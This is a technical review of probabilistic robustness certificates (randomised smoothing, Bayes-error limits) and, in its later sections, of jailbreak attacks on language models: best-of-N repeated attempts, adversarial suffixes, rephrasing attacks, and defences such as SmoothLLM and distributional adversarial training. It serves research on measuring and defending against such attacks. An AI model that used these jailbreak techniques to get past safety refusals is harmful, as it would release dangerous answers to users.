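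For clean images, the link between noise and attacks is an observation about trained networks, with exceptions. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small perturbations, but Ford and colleagues found it does no better than an ordinary network under noise.

They nevertheless recommended noise as a quick check on new defences. They tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Failing the check is a useful warning, although the MNIST network shows that a sound defence can fail it too. Passing doesn't confirm that a defence works, since networks trained on noise pass easily.

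Robustness to noise doesn't always extend to other random changes either. At the most severe reduction in contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier g from an existing network f. To label an image, g adds Gaussian noise to it many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer:

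$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \Pr_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\delta)=c\big]$$

Earlier researchers had proved that such a vote resists attacks, but their guarantees were weaker than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the strongest guarantee that the vote shares alone can support. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that f assigns to the winning class, and p_B the share it assigns to the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer under every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

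$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The same formula is safe with more classes, because the runner-up's probability can't exceed 1 − p_A. If the winning class is the true label, then p_A = 1 − P, and R equals the distance to a flat boundary. That distance only estimates how far away f's nearest error is, but it is a guaranteed lower bound on the distance to g's nearest error.

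The proof for two classes has four steps:

1. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. The vote changes only if f assigns less than half of the new noisy copies to the winning class A.
2. All we know about f is that it assigns A to a share p_A of the original noisy copies. We therefore look for the classifier with this share whose vote for A falls the most when the centre moves.
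3. Moving the centre makes points ahead of x, in the direction of δ, more likely and points behind it less likely. The worst classifier therefore answers A behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and something else in front of it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, justifies this step.
4. This boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x. After the move, the share of votes for A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

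A flat boundary is thus the worst case for the vote. Since f might have one, no one can prove a larger radius from p_A alone. If f is linear, g gives the same answers as f, and R is the true distance to the boundary.

For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and f labels 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat". The radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If an attacker moves the photograph by 1.0, f still labels at least 63% of the noisy copies "cat". If the attacker moves it by 1.5, the guaranteed share falls to 25%, so the majority label could change.

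This certificate applies to g, not f. In the example, f could misclassify the clean photograph, or one that differs from it by 0.01, without affecting the certificate, because errors in a small region change few votes. A developer who certifies an image by voting and then deploys the original network f has no worst-case guarantee.

### Counting the votes

For a neural network, p_A can only be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cat", the lower limit is about 98.9% and the certified radius falls from 1.16 to 1.15. If the limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

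The number of draws also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, this procedure can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, for the same reason that N draws without an error show only that P is below about 3/N (or 7/N at 99.9% confidence). Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million draws per image. Multilevel splitting estimates small probabilities with fewer draws, but Cohen and colleagues decided against Webb and colleagues' version because it seemed to lack a formal guarantee.

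On ImageNet, certifying one image took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer votes, and took 0.15 seconds with 100 votes. With so few votes, the result is sometimes too close for the classifier to decide, and it abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 votes. An attacker can't change the winner within the certified radius, but may be able to make the vote so close that the classifier usually abstains.

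The certificate holds for any f, but it is useful only if f is accurate on very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f with noise augmentation, which on its own gives little protection against attacks. The table shows their ImageNet results. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the size shown.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean images | Best noise level σ |
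|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify, so g faces its own trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

These radii are small by the standards of the earlier experiments. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change 1,000 colour values by 8 levels each on the 0-to-255 scale. But an ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, and changing all of them by 8 levels gives a perturbation of length 12.2. If an attacker may change every value, a radius of 0.5 protects against changes of only about a third of a level per value.

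### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Since the proof assumes nothing about f, researchers can improve the results by making f better at handling noise. In diffusion denoised smoothing, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2023, a diffusion model removes the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The denoiser and the classifier together count as f. As a baseline for ImageNet, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million.

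*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) adds an adversarial objective to the classifier's training. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7% at a radius of 0.75 and 3.8% at 1.00, giving the best results in the paper's comparison at both radii. Below a radius of 0.50, a 2019 method was still the best. It uses no denoiser and trains f on adversarial examples for the voting classifier.

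A single noise level can't suit both small and large radii, as the ImageNet results show. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun et al., 2026) therefore lets the noise level depend on the input. Cohen and colleagues' proof uses the same σ before and after the attack, so this works only if the attacker can't change the chosen noise level. On CIFAR-10, Sun et al. report relative gains in certified accuracy over earlier input-dependent methods of 15.6% at a radius of 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. The gains are relative, so a 20% gain would raise a certified accuracy of 40% to 48%.

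Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) argue in *RRISE* that drawing thousands of noisy copies of each input makes smoothing impractical for real-time systems, and they propose a surrogate that estimates the radius instead. An estimated radius is a certificate only if there is a proved limit on its error.

The same question arises for *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which reports much larger gains. It measures a perturbation by the sum of its pixel changes, so its radii aren't comparable with the Euclidean ones above. On CIFAR-10, it reports a certified accuracy of 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, while the best sampling method in its comparison falls from 69.8% to 29.2%. But it calculates the effect of noise on a locally linear approximation of the network, so these figures apply to the network itself only if the certificate accounts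 for the approximation error.

Many papers measure progress by the average certified radius over all test images, but *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues against this practice. One problem is that a method can raise the average by concentrating on images that were already safe. Under the radius formula, raising an easy image's vote share from 99% to 99.99% adds 1.39σ to its radius, while raising a hard image's share from 50% to 60% adds only 0.25σ.

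### Certifying the failure rate itself

A certificate that P is below a tolerance ρ can apply to the original network, so there is no need to deploy a vote. Examples include the proof in *PROVEN* and Tit and colleagues' statistical test.

*PRoA* (2022) extends the statistical approach to changes such as rotation and brightness. It draws random changes until it determines, with a chosen confidence, whether P is above or below the tolerance, or until it reaches a limit on the number of draws. With a tolerance of 5%, 180 draws without an error are enough for 99.99% confidence, but images with P close to 5% need many more. *PRoA* took longer on average than the methods it was compared with because its loose error bounds require more samples.

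On 500 ImageNet pictures under random rotation, the standard network ResNetV2-50 had a certified accuracy of 57.8%. This should mean that for 57.8% of the pictures, rotation causes an error at most 5% of the time. The paper's explanation puts the chance at "more than 5%", which is presumably a mistake.

*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) argues that existing probabilistic methods cover the whole neighbourhood of an input but are imprecise, so the true share of adversarial examples may exceed the "guarantee". This objection is fair for estimates without an error bound, such as those from splitting. A valid confidence limit already allows for sampling error, but it still depends on choosing the right perturbation distribution.

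### The limit set by overlapping labels

Some images don't have a single right label. When people relabelled the CIFAR-10 test images, they disagreed on more than a third of them. If 70% of people would call a blurred picture a cat and 30% a dog, even the best classifier is wrong about it 30% of the time. The lowest average error any classifier could achieve is called the Bayes error.

Robustness raises this minimum, because a robust classifier must also give the same answer throughout an image's neighbourhood. No classifier can do so near the point where the label changes from "cat" to "dog". *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* applies this argument to worst-case robustness. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, extend it to robustness at a tolerance ρ, which they write as κ. They count an image as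 a success if the classifier labels it correctly and gives a different label to at most a fraction ρ of its neighbours.

They first proved that the best classifier for this standard gives every input the label it most often gives that input's neighbours. They then took three kinds of trained network and replaced each network's answer for an input with its most common answer across 100 neighbours. The table gives the percentage of successes at ρ = 10% for a set of clothing pictures and for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255.

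| Training method | FashionMNIST, single answer | FashionMNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, single answer | CIFAR-10, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | 84.12 | 87.48 | 76.07 | 81.38 |
| Randomised smoothing | 86.29 | 88.13 | 87.98 | 88.95 |
| CVaR | 88.50 | 91.07 | 90.63 | 90.77 |

Zhang and Sun state that voting always helps. It did in all their experiments, but the theorem doesn't prove it. An optimal classifier has to agree with the vote among its own answers, but voting doesn't necessarily improve a flawed classifier.

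They also showed that tolerance-based robustness implies a small amount of worst-case robustness. If the best classifier for budget ε passes at an input, no perturbation of up to

$$\varepsilon\big(1-(2\rho)^{1/d}\big)$$

per pixel can change its answer. At ρ = 10%, this is 55% of ε when the input has two dimensions, but only 0.05% of ε for a CIFAR-10 image. With a budget of 2/255, that is about a thousandth of a brightness level. The guarantee also requires the optimal classifier, so it doesn't cover a trained network.

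At this tolerance the worst-case requirement almost disappears, so overlapping labels reduce accuracy very little. On the high-dimensional datasets, Zhang and Sun's limit for probabilistic robustness is close to the limit for ordinary accuracy and more than 27% higher than the limit for worst-case robustness. On two small artificial datasets, the limit rose steeply as the tolerance increased from zero and had almost stopped rising by ρ = 40%.

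The limit depends on an estimate of how ambiguous the labels are, so it is safer to treat it as a rough guide than as a ceiling. On CIFAR-10, CVaR training came within 0.2% of the limit, which puts the limit at roughly 91%. Robey and colleagues had already reported 91.45% at the same tolerance with four times the noise budget, though the two definitions of success differ slightly.

### What the probability in a guarantee ranges over

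In *PRoA*'s result for ResNetV2-50, the 57.8% is a share of images, the 5% is a share of rotations, and the 99.99% is the confidence that the conclusion drawn from sampling is correct. Blohm et al. (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, check robustness at randomly sampled inputs to derive a guarantee about the model as a whole. The number of samples they need doesn't depend on the number of pixels or classes.

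In other guarantees, the model itself is random. Maeshima and Otsuka (2024), in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, studied Gaussian-process classifiers, which give each input a normal distribution of scores with mean μ and standard deviation s. Their classifier draws one score from this distribution and answers −1 if it is negative and +1 otherwise. If the right answer is +1, an adversarial example succeeds with probability Φ(−μ/s). This formula resembles the one for a flat boundary, but here s measures the model's uncertainty and the input is not random.

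The bound on this probability uses only the original training image and the most similar training image from the other class. More training data can only reduce the model's uncertainty, so two images give the largest possible s. The bound assumes that the remaining data barely change μ.

To check the bound, they trained classifiers on pairs of ImageNet classes and moved each image a distance of 10 towards the nearest image of the other class, which was about 90 away on average. The bound held for between 98.98% and 99.99% of the images, depending on the settings, even though the calculation ignored the effect of the other data. But the theorem also assumes that μ is positive. A classifier that used the mean score would therefore be right at every point the theorem covers, so the attack can succeed there only because the classifier draws its answer at random.

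A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) samples the possible outputs of such a network and uses CVaR to describe the worst of them.

Training is random too, because it depends on the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (ICML 2026), Taheri and Zamani certify models against an attacker who alters the training data within a fixed budget. Their attacker can always act, and the probability comes from the training process, whereas Mahloujifar and colleagues' attacker reaches a random share of the examples.

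Taheri and Zamani treat training as a system whose state is the network's parameters, and use a barrier certificate to show that the parameters probably stay in a safe region. In its simplest form, the certificate is a non-negative function of the parameters that is at least 1 wherever the model is unacceptable and doesn't rise on average from one training step to the next. If the function starts at 0.05, the chance that training ever reaches an unacceptable model is at most 5%. They represent this function with a neural network and check it on sampled cases, so their guarantee also has a confidence level for the sampling. They tested the method on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

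| What varies | Example | What the guarantee means | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations of one input | *PROVEN*, *PRoA* | At most a fraction ρ of random perturbations cause an error | An attacker can search for one that does |
| Inputs | Blohm et al. | Most inputs from the tested distribution are robust | An attacker can choose one that isn't |
| Test draws | Cohen and colleagues | The sampled radius is valid with probability at least 99.9% | An unlucky sample can give too large a radius |
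| The model's answer | Maeshima and Otsuka | A given adversarial example succeeds with at most a stated probability | The model can draw a wrong answer |
| The model's training | Taheri and Zamani | Training on poisoned data probably gives an accurate model | A particular training run can fail |

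## Models that answer at random: repeated attempts against language models

Maeshima and Otsuka's classifier draws its answer at random, so the same adversarial example can fail on one call and succeed on the next. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, define a probabilistic classifier as a random function φ, which returns a new, independent draw from a distribution over labels each time someone queries it. They define its adversarial risk as

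$$\mathrm{AR} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\varphi(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The formula takes the maximum after the random draw, so it describes an attacker who knows the result of the draw before choosing a perturbation. In the earlier example, five perturbations each fool the model on 40% of calls. If their outcomes are independent, the formula gives 92%, the probability that at least one of them works. But an attacker who has to commit to one perturbation succeeds only 40% of the time. To describe an attacker with a single attempt and no foreknowledge, the formula should take the maximum outside the expectation over φ.

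Most attackers can try more than once. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested several defences that randomise a classifier's answers and found that they added almost no robustness against an attack that repeats its queries where the answers are noisy.

### One request, many attempts

A language model may refuse a harmful request 99 times and answer it on the hundredth. Let P now be the probability that one attempt at a given request produces a harmful answer. The randomness can come from the model's choice of words and from small changes to the prompt. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − P)ᴺ, so

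$$\Pr[\text{at least one success in } N \text{ attempts}] = 1-(1-P)^N$$

With P = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 459. Reaching 99% takes about 4.6/P attempts, so lowering P to 0.01% raises the number to about 46,000. A program can make that many attempts far more easily than a person typing by hand. Automated attacks therefore try many variations of the same request until one succeeds.

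The formula stops applying if a provider blocks an account after a few refused requests, since later attempts then depend on earlier ones.

### Why the average grows more slowly

The formula holds for one request, but applying it to the average P of a set of requests overestimates how many of them an attacker will break. The table shows the expected share of requests broken in four cases, all with an average P of 1%.

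| Attempts per request | P = 1% for all | P = 2% for half, 0 for the rest | P spread evenly from 0 to 2% | P mostly near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% | 56.9% | 33.5% |
| 1,000 | >99.9% | 50.0% | 95.0% | 60.7% |
| 10,000 | >99.9% | 50.0% | 99.5% | 77.8% |

In the last column, P follows a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. Its density near zero is proportional to $P^{\alpha-1}$, with α = 0.25. About 43% of the requests have a P below 0.1%, so they usually take many attempts to succeed.

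After N attempts, the requests still unbroken are mostly those with P below about 1/N. With this density, the share of such requests follows a power law, proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, so each tenfold increase in N multiplies the unbroken share by $10^{-\alpha}$. This factor is 0.56 in the last column and 0.1 in the evenly spread case, where α = 1.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used this to explain a result from Hughes and colleagues (2024). The average success of repeated attacks had approached 100% along a power law, although the formula predicts an exponential approach for each request. Schaeffer and colleagues checked 159 harmful prompts individually and found the exponential pattern on each. They also proved that the average follows a power law if the density of P behaves like a power of P near zero and, under mild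 conditions, only then.

Llama 3 8B, the exception in the data, fits this explanation. Its attack success rate approached 100% faster than any power law. The attacks succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the average down.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

A developer could estimate P for each request from 100 attempts, put the estimates into the formula and average the results. The average is usually too low. A request with P = 0.2% has an 82% chance of surviving all 100 attempts, in which case its estimated P is zero and the formula predicts that it will never break. Its true chance of breaking within 1,000 attempts is 86%.

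Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by fitting a beta distribution to the success counts of all the requests together. A request without a success then counts as one with a low P, not necessarily zero. If S(N) is the share of requests broken after N attempts, the fitted distribution gives

$$S(N)\approx 1-C\,N^{-\alpha}, \qquad 1-S(1000)\approx \big(1-S(100)\big)\times 10^{-\alpha}$$

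The second form needs only α and the share of requests already broken. If 30% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α = 0.4, about 12% should remain unbroken after 1,000.

The test used 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges, which decide whether an answer is harmful. Across the twelve combinations, predictions based on 100 attempts of the share of requests broken after 1,000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the results table supports 1.66. In the worst case, the method predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

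The choice of judge can matter more than the forecast error. For one attack on Llama, the share broken after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other.

Success on a single attempt is also a poor guide to which attack is more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The value of α helps to explain such reversals. By Feng and colleagues' formula, risk grows more slowly when α is smaller. Halving the unbroken share takes 16 times as many attempts at α = 0.25, but only twice as many at α = 1. They mistakenly write that risk grows quickly when α is small.

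*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits the same kind of distribution and varies the number of attempts per question to use the sampling budget more efficiently.

Predictions far beyond the tested range depend on the assumed shape of the distribution of P near zero, because a hundred attempts can hardly distinguish a P of one in 10,000 from one in a billion. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives different growth laws from different assumptions about the most resistant requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) rejects the clean power law and uses a log-normal distribution, which has so little weight near zero that the unbroken share would eventually fall faster than any power of N. It also argues that the apparent switch to exponential growth in earlier data could come from the small number of requests. This is plausible, because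 any finite set has a most resistant request, and once only that one is left, the single-request formula applies.

### Measuring a small P directly

Better estimates of P for individual requests would reduce the need for such assumptions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, the technique behind PAT's weights. The method draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weights each answer by how much less or more likely the original model is to produce it. A harmful answer that the original is 100 times less likely to give counts as a hundredth of a success. The paper reports estimates of probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

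An estimate of this kind can still be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces the harmful answers that the original would give. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for rigorous lower and upper bounds on P instead. Ordinary sampling typically gives a lower bound of zero for a well-aligned model because it finds no harmful answers, so the method guides generation towards harmful text to raise this bound. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs the upper bound, because a lower bound can only prove that the model is unsafe.

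### Forecasting the first failure among many users

A provider may care less about how many requests an attacker can eventually break than about whether any harmful answer appears among millions of ordinary queries. If query i has probability P_i of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-P_i)$$

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million probability P of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. When P varies between queries, the first failures usually come from the queries with the highest P, whereas the power law for repeated attempts depends on those with the lowest.

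Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the highest P in a large set of queries from a much smaller set. They convert each P into a score, −log(−log P), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach each score. Extending the line predicts the highest score in a larger set. This amounts to assuming that −log P for the query with the highest P shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose the highest P is 0.01% among 100 queries and 0.1% among 1,000. Using natural logarithms, −log P has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more falls of a quarter give a highest P of about 0.6% among 10,000 queries and 2% among 100,000.

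For their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances, and tested two Claude models and the corresponding base models. For each query, P was the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful text, which they calculated from its word probabilities without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest P among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), compared with about 250 for a method that fitted a log-normal distribution to −log P. The log-normal method also forecast too low a value more often, 72% of the time compared with 34%.

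Errors this large make a single forecast less useful, but they matter less when a developer only wants to know whether a risk is closer to one in a million or one in a hundred. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, and three-quarters of the time the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest P would exceed 50%.

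In all of these tests, the small and large sets came from the same source. An attacker who learns from each refusal changes the distribution of queries, and the ten highest scores from last month's queries may then be of little use for predicting this month's.

### SmoothLLM: a vote over altered prompts

Some jailbreaks work by adding a suffix, a string of characters that a search program has optimised, to a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, observed that these suffixes are fragile, and built a defence on the same idea as randomised smoothing:

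1. Make several copies of the prompt and randomly change a share of the characters in each, for example 10%.
2. Run the language model on every copy.
3. Have an automated judge decide which answers are harmful.
4. If more than half are harmful, return one of those. Otherwise return one of the harmless answers.

Typing errors rarely hide the meaning of a request, but they tend to destroy the suffix, so the model refuses as it would have without the attack. With random character swaps and more than six copies, the success rate of one suffix attack fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from about 51% to below 1% on Llama 2, both models from 2023. Against PAIR, an attack that rephrases the request in ordinary language, the defence only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

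Altered prompts also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey, Wong and colleagues propose returning the answer to the original prompt whenever the vote finds no harm, and report that this restores performance on another test while keeping robustness similar. As described, this variant does not seem to stop a suffix attack, because the altered copies would lead to refusals, the vote would find no harm, and the system would return the harmful answer to the original prompt.

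### Certificates that depend on the attack

SmoothLLM's guarantee rests on an assumption about the suffix, called k-instability: the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. If a is the probability that one altered copy leads to a harmless answer, the defence with n copies succeeds with probability

$$D=\sum_{t=\lceil n/2\rceil}^{n}\binom{n}{t}a^t(1-a)^{n-t}$$

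This is the chance that at least half of the copies are harmless. Under k-instability, *a* is the chance that at least k changes land in the suffix. This certificate covers only suffixes that satisfy the k-instability assumption, unlike the certificate in randomised smoothing, which covers every perturbation up to a certain size.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna. Attack success declined gradually as more characters changed and did not drop to zero at any k. They therefore allow an attack to succeed with probability at most ζ even after k or more changes. (They write ε for ζ.) If X is the number of random swaps that land in the suffix, this gives

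$$a \ge (1-\zeta)\,\Pr[X\ge k], \qquad \Pr[X=i]=\binom{s}{i}\binom{m-s}{c-i}\Big/\binom{m}{c}$$

m is the prompt's length, s is the suffix's length and c is the number of characters the defence swaps. The formula ignores the small chance that a swap replaces a character with itself.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked case, an organisation wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time and accepts ζ = 5%. For Llama 2, the attack's fitted success rate after k changes to the suffix is $0.292e^{-0.376k}+0.013$, which first falls below 5% at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters. At least six changes land in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so a is at least 92.9%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies, but by their formula two are enough for the defence to succeed 99.5% of the time, because a tie counts as harmless.

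The more serious problem is that the fitted 5% is an average over many suffixes and, as with repeated attempts, an average can hide large differences. The certificate requires a limit for each suffix. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive any number of changes and the rest always fail after six. The average is still 5%, but extra votes don't help against the resistant suffixes. With ten copies, the certificate would guarantee more than 99.99% success, but the actual rate would be about 95%.

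A 95% success rate is also modest for a defence that draws new random changes on every call. If each call has a 95% chance of stopping an attack, an attacker who submits the same prompt 90 times has a 99% chance of getting through. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's threat model excludes attackers who adapt to the defence's random changes, and they tested only models with seven billion parameters.

### Training on a distribution of prompts

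SmoothLLM leaves the model unchanged. Adversarial training can lower P directly, but *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing methods search too narrowly around a fixed set of prompts. A model can learn to resist an optimised attack and still answer the same request when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language.

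Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), combines an average over prompts with a worst-case search around each one:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \mathcal D_{\text{harm}},\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,\big(\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here y is a harmful answer and $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a refusal. A diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position, generates prompts x that could plausibly lead to y. The perturbation δ changes the model's internal vectors for the prompt to make the harmful answer more likely relative to the refusal. Training then lowers that relative likelihood, while the KL term keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to what they were.

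Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 most effective, for a total of 1,600. They tested the trained models on 100 behaviours from a different collection. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B, in per cent. The "any attack" column is the share of behaviours for which at least one of five attacks succeeded, and the last column is how often the model answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

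| Training | Optimised suffixes | Repeated random changes | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Worst-case search only | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Both (DAT) | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

Each half of the method has a large weakness that the other half fixes. After training on the sampled prompts alone, repeated random changes still break 88% of behaviours. The best earlier method in the comparison had an "any attack" rate of 77%. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT reduced the "any attack" rate to 18%, compared with 75% for the best alternative, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 74.8% to 46.4%.

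The result is good evidence that DAT's protection carries over to new behaviours. It is weaker evidence for prompts from a different generator, because the strongest attack in the test uses the same kind of diffusion sampling as DAT's training.

Hu and colleagues also prove that if the diffusion model's prompts are close in distribution to real ones, the average worst-case loss on the two will be close. But the theorem applies to all of the generated prompts, and they trained on only the most effective 1.6%. At equal helpfulness, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour gave 78% robustness to diffusion prompts, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. Much of DAT's success therefore comes from concentrating on hard cases, which the theorem doesn't cover.

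*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) describes WARDEN, a method that focuses on hard adversarial examples by giving them more weight instead of selecting them. It minimises the highest average loss that any reweighting of the examples can produce, provided the weights stay within a set distance of equal. PAT's importance weights, by contrast, give harder examples less weight.
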